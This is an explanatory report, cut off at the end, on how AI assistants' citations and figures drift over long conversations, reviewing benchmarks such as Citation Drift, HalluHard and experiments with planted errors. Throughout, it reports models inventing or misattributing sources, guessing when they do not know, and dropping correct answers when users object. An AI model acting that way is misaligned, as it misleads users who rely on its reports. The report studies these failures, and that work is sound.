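# How citations, facts and figures lose accuracy over long conversations with AI systems

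## What it means for an answer to be grounded, and for grounding to drift

In work on AI assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a claim is grounded if it has a supporting source that a reader can find and check, such as a journal article, a court judgment, a web page or a table in a file the user uploaded. People use these assistants for literature reviews, legal research and data analysis, often in conversations that run to dozens of messages. An assistant may report a figure correctly and cite the right source early in such a conversation, then later report a different figure or credit the right figure to the wrong paper.

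Grounding drift is a decline, over the turns of one conversation, in how well claims, citations and figures match their sources. (A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it.) It differs from "context drift", in which a model's replies move away from the user's goals and instructions. For example, a summary can keep exactly the tone and length the user asked for and still misquote its source. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied context drift in *Drift No More?* and found that it levelled off instead of growing without limit.

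### How a chat works

The language model behind a chat assistant keeps no separate record of the conversation. Before each reply, it reads the transcript, which is the text of the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, calls the interface "stateless", meaning that nothing carries over between requests, so the developer's software sends the full history every time. OpenAI describes requests to its own models in the same way. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers, so that the software sends only the newest message. The model still needs the earlier text as input, and OpenAI bills for all of it again at each turn.

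Anthropic's guide also mentions that developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves, so those messages may not have come from Claude. If a developer inserts a reply that credits a paper with a figure of 40%, the model has no separate record of what it wrote and will most likely continue using that figure.

The context window is the most text a model can read at once, and software often trims the transcript before it reaches that limit. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that products such as Claude Code and Cursor discard tool output or summarise early turns. If the software removes a search result but keeps the assistant's sentence about it, that sentence is the only trace of the source left in the transcript.

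### Where the facts in a reply come from

A fact in a reply can come from training or from the transcript. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) uses "parametric knowledge" for what a model learns in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The transcript includes documents the user pasted in, search results, and the assistant's own earlier answers.

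When the text in a conversation conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model may follow either one, though Augenstein notes that models often ignore the text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts containing the statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question asking for Poland's capital. Larger models tended to stick with their training more often, but changing only the wording of the question could move the result by tens of percentage points. These were short prompts to models that are small by current standards, so the numbers probably don't transfer to a chat with a leading assistant. Even with a leading assistant, though, a user who has pasted in a paper cannot assume that a figure in the reply came from that paper.

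The transcript labels who wrote each message, but it doesn't mark which figures in earlier replies are wrong. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, describes the model's past answers as present in the text "right or wrong and unflagged either way". If an assistant misreports a paper at turn 4, the transcript at turn 20 contains both the paper and the misreport, and the model may draw on either.

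### Two ways for a citation to fail

In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist, or its title, authors, year or link is wrong. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written legal research reports in Chinese, includes a case where a model cited a "Public Data Management Regulation" and the checkers could find no valid legal source under that title. The paper classes this as a failure of existence.

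In a content failure, the source exists but does not support the claim attached to it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built around this distinction, gives the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a real set of test questions for language models, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the SimpleQA paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

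Content failures are harder to catch because most readers check only whether the source exists, and it does. Another report in *LegalCiteTrust* cited a real appellate judgment but presented one party's argument, which the court had rejected, as the court's conclusion.

Researchers differ on how to score partial support. Fan and colleagues fail a claim if any part of it lacks support. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) instead uses a five-level scale, because a claim can come from the source and still omit a critical qualifier. The graded scale seems more useful for measuring drift. If a claim loses one qualifier at turn 10 and another at turn 20, pass-or-fail scoring would register only the first loss.

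### How a figure goes wrong

Figures deserve separate treatment because a small change to one can be large in effect and invisible on the page.

- A digit changes. 12.4% turns into 14.2%, or 1,204 into 12,040. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), which sorted 234 correction notices from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, keeps wrong values and wrong numbers of digits as separate classes. Journalists make both mistakes without any help from AI.
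- The unit disappears or changes. A rise from 10% to 12% is two percentage points, or 20 percent; "a rise of 2 percent" is wrong.
- Rounding removes digits, sometimes more than once.
- The error range drops out, so that an estimate of "12.4%, give or take 1.9 points" becomes a flat 12.4%.
- The value attaches to the wrong item: another group of patients, another year, another measure.

That last kind is hard to catch, because a search for the number in the source will find it. In papers written by AI research agents, *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found standard deviations reported as means and an older model's scores reported as the new one's. Of the 53 unsupported claims it examined, 47 were real numbers in the wrong place. This can happen in a short chat too. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) shows a data-extraction conversation in which the assistant had dropped some entries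 and matched values to the wrong ones within four turns.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a user uploads a paper in which 149 of 1,204 patients (12.4%) had a particular side effect. Over a long conversation, the assistant restates the finding several times.

| The assistant's wording | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "12.4% of 1,204 patients", with the right citation | Correct |
| "about 12%" | Harmless in conversation |
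| "one in eight" | Harmless taken alone |
| "15%" | Error |
| "15%", credited to another paper | The same error, plus a content failure |

"About 12%" is rounded correctly, and the word "about" shows that it is rounded, but the phrase omits the sample size of 1,204 patients. With that many patients, sampling error puts a 95% range of roughly 10.5% to 14.3% around the figure; with 121 patients, the same percentage would have a range of roughly 6.5% to 18%. The omission hardly matters in a chat, where the full version is a few messages up, but it would matter in a finished report.

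Some would object even to the rounding. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) describes a case where the numbers in a source differed by 278, but the citing text gave the difference as 300. The model checking the citation correctly calculated 278 but accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation. The paper counts this as a numeric error that the checker should have caught. That standard is reasonable where a sentence presents a number as the source's own finding, and a bare "12%" might fail it.

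Rounding is safe only when it starts from the source figure each time. "One in eight" is 12.5%, which is closer to the original 12.4% than "about 12%" was. But 12.5% is halfway between 10% and 15%, so it could then be rounded up to 15%, while rounding the original 12.4% to the nearest five gives 10%. Each step looks like ordinary rounding, yet 15% is about a fifth too high. It implies 181 patients instead of 149 and falls outside the sampling range.

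For the last step, suppose the user had also uploaded a second paper on the same drug, and the assistant credits the 15% to that one. This is a content failure because the second paper exists. If the assistant had invented the title, it would be a reference failure. The number and the credit are now both wrong, and each has to be corrected separately. A reader who opens the second paper and doesn't find the figure may well conclude that the assistant made it all up, even though it is based on a real finding.

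### Telling drift from other errors

Drift requires an earlier, better answer. If the assistant had written "15%" in its first answer and then repeated it, the figure would have been false from the start, but it would not have drifted.

Chance is a more difficult confounder. Models choose their words partly at random, and a search may return different pages each time, so the same question can get different answers with no conversation involved. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to single questions that call for a list. Two answers to the same question put a different item first 32% of the time, though answers varied less for objective questions than for matters of taste. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) found that search assistants cited different sources when a query was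 repeated, even at ten-minute intervals, while the cited pages had barely changed. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* reports that researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of more than 700 scientific hypotheses was true or false, and it was consistent on only 73% of them.

Turning the randomness down does not solve the problem either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran AI agents ten times on the same tasks and found that their success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across runs. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness) to zero did not narrow the spread.

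The model itself may also have changed, since a conversation can stretch over days and providers don't always announce updates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 access points to models every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, with signs that undisclosed ones were common. On six days in September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data, wrote longer comments and scored proposed reforms lower. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) takes this as a sign that Anthropic served a different model or configuration under the same name. A person using the chat window could have noticed the difference only by asking the model about itself.

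Differences due to chance also need to be separated from differences due to version changes. Researchers usually measure how often one version disagrees with itself and look for change beyond that rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, in which the rates of self-disagreement were 2.8% and 7.0% and the changes between versions were large on several tasks. Answers from assistants that search the web can also vary because the sources they retrieve change. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that the links behind Google's AI Overviews overlapped by only 18% between runs, compared with 45% for ordinary search results.

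### The comparison that shows drift

A researcher can isolate drift by asking the same question early in the conversation, late in it, and in a fresh conversation that contains the same source.

| Early | Late | Fresh | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Grounding drift |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | An error present from the start |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | A changed model or source, or a fresh prompt that leaves something out |
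| Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Chance variation |

One try at each point is too few to identify drift. An assistant that answers correctly four times in five, with no drift, will still be right early, wrong late and right fresh in about 13% of single trials (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8). With five tries at each point, and a requirement of at least four right answers early and fresh and at most one late, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.4%. Handa and Azad (2026) ran each question five times for this reason in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, a study of assistants that look up documents.

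The fresh conversation should run at the same time as the late question, so that both get the same version of the model. It also has to restate whatever the question depends on. In one real chat that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a user who had asked for references writes "The second one is not working", which is meaningless without the earlier messages. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) compared answers to the last message of a conversation with and without the preceding messages. The answers differed materially in 44.7% of cases, and those given with the full conversation were better on average. A fresh test that leaves out needed context would therefore understate how much the long conversation has drifted.

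Keeping the question identical matters because, as Şenol argues, questions may get harder as a conversation goes on, so a falling score may reflect harder questions. But when testers repeat a question in the same conversation, the model can copy its earlier answer from the transcript. Testers can avoid this by taking two copies of the transcript, cutting one short, and adding the question once to the end of each. The model works only from the text it receives, so its answer in one copy can't affect its answer in the other. Asking twice in a single conversation is still useful for testing whether the assistant sticks to an answer it has already given.

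Even a clean result doesn't identify the cause, because a late question differs from a fresh one in several ways at once. The transcript is longer, the source is in a different position, and the assistant's own replies are present. Şenol narrows down the cause by sending the same user messages with and without the model's replies, but warns that this changes the length as well as the content. Handa and Azad present a question whole, split into a list of clues in one message, or split into one clue per turn, which separates the effect of rewording from the effect of conversation.

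Five mechanisms can cause drift. A model tends to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in the transcript, which is known as self-conditioning. It can lose track of a source that is still in the transcript, depending on how much text there is and where the source sits. It can abandon a correct answer when the user asks a follow-up question or objects. Compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary so that the conversation fits the context window, can remove a figure or citation needed to answer a later question. And when a user asks for a new draft, the model may write out the whole text again, and any citation or number in it can change.

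## What happens to citations from one turn to the next

Two studies score an AI system's citations at every turn of a conversation. In one, four Llama models kept changing their reference lists over five turns, though the study's published numbers contradict each other. In the other, HalluHard, citations failed more often in later turns on questions about law, research and medicine, while programming errors became rarer. Neither study tested the same model on the later questions in a new conversation, so it isn't clear how much of the change was caused by the earlier turns.

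### A five-turn test with known papers

*Citation Drift* (Ram, 2025) tested four models from Meta's Llama family, using 12 paragraphs and 36 real papers, three per paragraph, from six fields. Most of the papers are famous, so a model that has learned any references has probably learned these. They include the papers behind BERT and GPT-3 in language processing, ResNet in computer vision and AlphaFold in biology.

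Every conversation had the same five requests:

1. Summarise the paragraph and list its central references.
2. Explain how each cited work supports the claims.
3. Rewrite the text for a graduate student.
4. Explain it to a 12-year-old.
5. Add three related papers and integrate them.

Each request included a format for the references: title, authors, year, venue and DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give an article), one per line. Ram set the temperature to zero and capped replies at 1,024 tokens, very roughly 750 words. A program then extracted citations from each reply by searching for DOIs, links, author-year mentions and references in the full format.

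The main measures compare sets. If Cₜ is the set of citations in the reply at turn t, then:

- **Stability** = |Cₜ ∩ Cₜ₊₁| / |Cₜ ∪ Cₜ₊₁|, the citations that appear in both of two consecutive replies, divided by those that appear in at least one.
- **Drift rate** = |Cₜ △ Cₜ₊₁| / |Cₜ ∪ Cₜ₊₁|, the citations that appear in only one of the two replies, divided by the same total.
- **Fabrication rate** = invented or incorrect citations, divided by all citations.

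Suppose one reply cites papers A, B and C and the next cites A, B and D. Two papers appear in both replies and four appear in at least one, so stability is 2/4, or 0.5. C and D each appear in only one reply, so the drift rate is also 0.5.

Ram also measures how varied the changes are, using drift entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of change type i. It is zero if a model always makes the same type of change, such as dropping references, and rises as the types become more mixed.

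| Model | Stability | Drift rate | Fabrication rate | Drift entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 0.481 | 0.197 | 0.377 | 1.114 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.104 | 0.293 | 0.385 |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 0.000 | 0.239 | 0.762 | 0.807 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.856 | 1.005 |

By these figures, two of the models carried no citations over from one reply to the next, and 86% of Scout's citations were invented or incorrect. Ram advises researchers to use Maverick for citation work and to avoid Scout.

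### Problems with the numbers

The study had 48 conversations, 12 with each of 4 models. Ram's figure of "240 conversations" counts each of the five turns in a conversation separately (4 models × 12 paragraphs × 5 turns).

A more serious problem is that the drift rate and stability should add up to 1, but they don't. Every citation in a pair of replies appears either in both or in only one, and Ram accepts in the appendix that the drift rate equals 1 minus stability. Maverick's drift rate should therefore be 0.519, but the table has 0.197. Scout's and the 8B model's should both be 1.000, but the table has 0.232 and 0.239.

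The sums would fall below 1 if the program gave zero on both measures whenever two consecutive replies contained no citations, but that doesn't explain the reported figures. Each model has 48 pairs of consecutive replies (12 conversations with four pairs each), so under that rule each sum multiplied by 48 should be a whole number. For the 70B model, the result is 7.7 (0.161 × 48). Something else must have gone wrong, and the published formulas don't show what.

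The two zeros are hard to believe anyway. A single paper shared between two replies, out of six cited, would have raised a model's average to 0.003. The second request asks about "each cited work" in the previous reply, yet the 8B model and Scout supposedly never cited the same work in two consecutive replies. The text also describes Maverick as eight times more stable than the 8B model, which is impossible if the 8B model scored zero. Maverick's score is about eight times that of the 70B model, so "8B" may be a mistake for "70B".

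Even with correct arithmetic, the last request would distort the scores. A perfect model would cite the same three papers for four turns and then add three more, as asked. Its stability would be 1 for the first three pairs of replies and 3/6 for the last, so the highest average a model can get while following the requests is 0.875.

Comparing only neighbouring replies can give a model that corrects a mistake a lower score than one that never does. Suppose an otherwise perfect model swaps one of the three papers for a wrong one at turn 2 and never corrects it. The four pairs score 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, an average of 0.75. If the model instead makes the swap at turn 3 and restores the right paper at turn 4, the pairs score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.625.

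The fabrication rate depends on what the program counted as real. Ram checked citations against the known papers' DOIs and lists live DOI checking as future work. If the program compared citations only with the 36 known papers, it would have marked every genuine paper added at turn 5 as fabricated. A model that made no errors would then have 3 "fabrications" among its 18 citations, or 17%. That is far below Scout's 86%, but "incorrect" also covers a real paper with one wrong detail, and a model may give a famous paper's title correctly but get its DOI wrong. That is still a citation error, but a much less serious one than inventing a paper.

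Ram republished the table in *When AI Cannot Reproduce Itself* (2026), this time as evidence that models cannot reproduce their own output even with randomness turned off. The experiment doesn't test this, because reproducing an output means getting the same reply to the same input, and here each turn had a different request and a longer transcript. The paper defines citation drift as changes in response to "semantically equivalent prompts", but a request for three new papers is clearly not equivalent to the requests before it.

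I would not pick a model on the basis of this table, or quote its rates.

The measures are still usable with some changes. A tester could compare every reply with the first one and count how many of the original papers are still cited, treat differently written citations of the same paper as a match, and check new papers separately.

### HalluHard's three-turn conversations

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard from 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier test of AI legal research tools. A language model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. One of these questions is how survival analysis handles censored observations.

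After each of the first two answers, a second language model plays the user by reading the conversation and writing a follow-up question, which makes three turns in total. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the opening questions in each of the three citation fields and checked five claims per reply, which gives up to 1,500 claims per model in each field. In programming, they ran all 200 questions and judged each of the 600 replies as a whole.

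The checking procedure for a cited claim has four steps:

1. A language model extracts claims that have both a citation and some content attributed to it.
2. The system searches the web, with five candidate sources per round and at most five rounds. After each round, a model decides whether the evidence is sufficient or writes a better query.
3. The system opens the full text of the most promising results, typically up to two web pages and one PDF per round, and keeps the roughly 1,500 words most relevant to the claim.
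4. A judge model decides whether the source exists as cited, and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim that fails on either count is a "hallucination". If the judge cannot decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

Reading the full text is the main improvement over SAFE, an older checker that works from search-result snippets. A snippet seldom includes the table or footnote that a claim depends on.

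Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research replies. They agreed with each other 93.5% of the time on whether the source existed and 92.5% on whether it supported the claim. The judge matched their agreed verdicts 97.0% of the time on existence and 87.9% on support, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge 94% of the time on existence and 86% on support.

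So the judge disagrees with humans on roughly one in eight verdicts on support, and it is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It rejected a real physics article because the citation gave the pages as 637–644 and the record had 637–645. In a trademark case, it accepted a general rule about puns that the court never stated. Gaps of a few points between models therefore don't mean much.

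HalluHard counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the best system as producing "incorrect information" in nearly a third of cases, but some of that information may be true.

### Results with and without web search

The figures below are percentages of claims that failed, except in programming, where they are percentages of replies with at least one invented package, installation command or function. The average combines both kinds of percentage.

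| Model | Research | Medical | Legal | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search made a large difference in research and medicine. It did not help GPT-5.2 Thinking in law or Opus in programming, where the rates rose by two or three points, which is small enough to be noise.

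Larger models did better. The average failure rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for the full GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% for Opus. More reasoning helped less consistently. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high, while Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting. Both models cited more sources as the effort increased, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

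Fan and colleagues conclude that content failures are far more common than reference failures. For research questions, they report content failures in 73.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims without search and reference failures in 28.1%. But their published instructions to the judge require it to fail a claim on content whenever the reference fails, so the larger figure contains most of the smaller one. Subtracting reference failures from all failures leaves the claims where the source exists and doesn't support what the model wrote:

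| Research questions | All failures | Reference failures | Real source, unsupported claim | Unsupported share of claims with a real source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% | 66% |
| With search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% | 74% |
| With search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% | 24% |

Without search, the two kinds of failure are closer in frequency than the published figures suggest, especially for Opus. With search, invented references become rare, but nearly half of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims still cite a real source that doesn't support them, almost the same proportion as without search.

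Opus improved much more, possibly because of the sources it cited. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved, so GPT may have described papers it had seen only in part. For a user who needs primary sources, Opus's lower error rate may be a smaller advantage than it appears.

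### Do citations get worse over the three turns?

The failure rate rose over the conversation in law, research and medicine, but fell in programming. Fan and colleagues show the increase in charts, without giving the values for each turn. The Decoder reports that the increase held for every model tested.

Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to self-conditioning, in which earlier errors lead to more errors. Their evidence is that some wrong references from the first turn came back later. They counted these for research questions, with search off:

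| Model | Wrong references in turn 1 | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20.5%) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 152 | 19 (12.5%) |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 223 | 21 (9.4%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 331 | 21 (6.3%) |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 (5.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (3.9%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 433 | 16 (3.7%) |

The seven models repeated 137 of 1,860 wrong references, or about 7%. This is a problem for anyone who takes a repeated citation as a sign that the assistant is sure of it. But it is weak evidence about why the error rate rose, because repeating an old error keeps the rate where it was. For the rate to rise, the models would have to repeat wrong references more often than right ones, or make new errors more often. Fan and colleagues don't report how often the models repeated correct references, and a model that stays on one topic will naturally cite some papers twice.

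The later questions may simply be harder. One of the opening legal questions is whether a witness may repeat what a mechanic said about his travel plans, which can be answered with a general rule of evidence. Under the instructions, legal follow-ups must be "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles". Good answers to these will often have to name particular cases and report what the courts held, so they contain many more details that could be wrong.

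In another experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about things that don't exist and others about obscure real things, such as the DOI of a six-citation paper on blood plasma donors. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. This suggests that errors will rise if follow-up questions move from well-known to obscure material, even if the conversation itself doesn't make the models less accurate.

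Fan and colleagues explain the programming results this way. Those conversations start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention. The scoring may exaggerate the fall, because one invented function fails a whole reply and a short fix contains fewer functions than a full program. In law or medicine, a narrower question tends to require more obscure sources. Narrowing could therefore produce both trends without self-conditioning.

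The judge's pass-or-fail scoring could also add to the rise, because it makes a detailed claim more likely to fail than a simple one. If specific questions lead to more detailed claims, the failure rate would go up even if the model were no less careful.

Early errors can also spread through the questions, because the model playing the user reads the earlier answers before it writes a follow-up. If the first answer cites a court case that doesn't exist, the next question may ask what the court decided, and the tested model then has to admit the mistake or invent a judgment. Real users who trust an answer ask such follow-ups too. This would be genuine drift, but stopping the model from copying its old citations wouldn't be enough to fix it. The model would also have to be more willing to challenge the question.

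HalluHard leaves out two comparisons that would help explain the rise. Asking the same models the third-turn questions in fresh conversations, reworded to stand alone, would show how much of the rise comes from the questions. Replacing a false first answer with a corrected one, then asking the same follow-ups, would show how much comes from the early errors. The upward trend is good evidence that a user should expect more bad citations by the third question of a conversation like these, but much weaker evidence that the length of the conversation causes the increase. The trend also covers only three turns, while a long research chat has dozens.

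### How often newer models guess

The newest models in HalluHard date from December 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. A more recent measurement covers a related problem, that models often answer when they don't know. It comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions in fields including law, health and science, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Models may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

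| Model | Guessing rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

A model can know a great deal and still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on the same test. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One has a guessing rate of 59%, so it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, which means 28% of its answers are wrong. The other has a rate of 4%, so it gives one or two wrong answers, under 3% of its answers. A user who can't check the answers would be much better off with the second model, despite their equal accuracy.

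In its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight and avoiding wrong guesses a 5% weight. The same October update removed from the test public questions and ones that had become too easy, added new questions and corrected others, so rates from earlier versions aren't directly comparable with current ones.

These are single answers, with no conversation and no cited source to check, so they can't be converted into a rate of failed citations at turn 3. They are most relevant to the start of a conversation, when a model that guesses puts an unsupported claim into the transcript, and both the user and the model may build on it. Once the model has found a real source, a low guessing rate offers less protection against errors, because a model can decline every question it can't answer and still misreport a paper without detecting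 the mistake.

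## How the growing transcript affects the next answer

As a transcript grows, a model's earlier errors may lead it to make new ones (self-conditioning), or it may lose track of earlier sources. HalluHard found that models repeat wrong references, but this is only weak evidence of self-conditioning. The cleanest test of self-conditioning uses arithmetic.

Most of the evidence on both problems is indirect in this way. Only two of the studies below score citations, and both use the same summary-writing task. A third, MARS-Bench, tests models on facts from earlier in the conversation. The others use sums, counters, code and database queries, or use a judge model to pick the better reply, so applying their results to citations is an inference.

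### A running total with planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the user sends a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. The list stays in the transcript, so the task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

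The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest got the first total right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a steady error rate of 1% per turn, it would take 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5).

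But accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. An old mistake can't lower later scores by itself, because Sinha and colleagues count a reply as right if it adds the correct number to the previous total, even when that total was already wrong.

To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If none of the invented replies are wrong, any decline since turn 1 must come from the length of the transcript. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong replies rises, the errors must be responsible, because the length stays the same.

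Both effects appeared, but larger models showed only one of them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but they got worse as the planted errors increased.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and after a long run of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. The same training lets a model pick up a format from a few examples. The Gemma 3 models also copied the form of their old replies. When the transcript left out the reasoning from earlier turns, they stopped reasoning before they answered, although the prompt still included the instruction to do so.

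The models were almost perfect over long conversations when the user asked only for the number beside each word, with no total to keep. Quoting a figure from a paper resembles this easier task, while counting how many studies support a claim is closer to keeping a running total, since each answer builds on the last. But the models made so few lookup mistakes that their transcripts were nearly free of errors, so we can't tell from this result what happens after a run of misquoted figures.

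### Reasoning, self-checking and a shorter history

Reasoning before answering made the largest difference. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which they learn through reinforcement learning, were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after one with no errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards success at the task over likely-sounding text, and because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. The reasoning they read didn't refer back to earlier answers.

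Ordinary models from the Gemma 3 family still got worse as errors increased, even when told to think step by step. This test is less clean, though, because the researchers had to invent the earlier reasoning as well as the answers.

The leading assistants now reason before answering, so they may be much less prone to self-conditioning than the models in the main experiment. I am cautious about assuming they are immune, because the protection appeared in one model family on one arithmetic task, and reasoning models in HalluHard still repeated some of their wrong references.

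Self-checking helped less. Sinha and colleagues told models to check the previous total at each turn and recalculate it from the beginning if necessary. The Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate longer when it was given only the most recent turns, and the fewer it was given, the longer it stayed accurate. But this task suits the method unusually well, because only the latest total and the word list matter. In a research conversation, removing earlier turns could remove the paper the user is asking about. It would be safer to keep the sources and remove old answers, which requires software that can tell them apart.

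There is some evidence of self-conditioning outside arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs by AI agents and judged that the failure resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are rough estimates, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try.

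### A wrong number that persists

An old error can also survive unchanged. Serval (2026) tested this in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* with a counter that the model writes in every reply and reads back before the next one.

The model, Qwen3-8B without thinking, received 400 records, one per message. For each, it had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy the record's code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a random string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Without intervention, the model made no counting errors in 20 runs (8,000 steps).

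Serval then changed the count in one of the model's replies, at around step 100, to a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number, and its count was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. All the records were still in the transcript, so the model could in principle have counted them again. When Serval repeated the experiment but stated the correct count before each later message, the model recovered within two steps in all 20 runs.

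This looks a lot like an assistant that keeps misquoting a paper the user has pasted in. One important difference is that the counting task told the model to carry its previous value forward, while a user who asks what a paper found gives no such instruction. Running the same experiment with a paper and a planted misquotation would be easy, and the results would be more relevant to citations.

Extra text could make the model lose count even without a planted error. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each message, the model miscounted at some point in all 20 runs. Assistants that search the web or use stored memories also add text to the conversation, though that text is usually more relevant.

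A shorter version of the experiment, with 200 steps, tested whether reminders could prevent the damage:

| Added before each message | Runs with a counting error |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and neutral filler | 19 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and the correct count | 0 of 20 |

A single reminder after the first error was less dependable. Of 15 runs that went wrong, four recovered and stayed correct to the end, four recovered and later slipped again, and five never recovered. Of the other two, one was correct only briefly and one had too few steps left to judge. The reminders came from a program that always had the correct count, whereas a user would have to get the correct figure from the source.

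The duplicate check is the part of this experiment most like maintaining a bibliography, where an assistant has to judge whether a paper is already on the list. In the first 200 steps, the model wrongly reported a new code as a duplicate once in 3,860 chances. In the last 200, it did so 39 times in 3,740. It also missed 20 of 80 repeats when the original was 150 steps back, compared with 11 of 220 when it was 5 or 40 steps back. These rates come from one small model and shouldn't be applied to a leading assistant.

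### Requests that arrive in pieces

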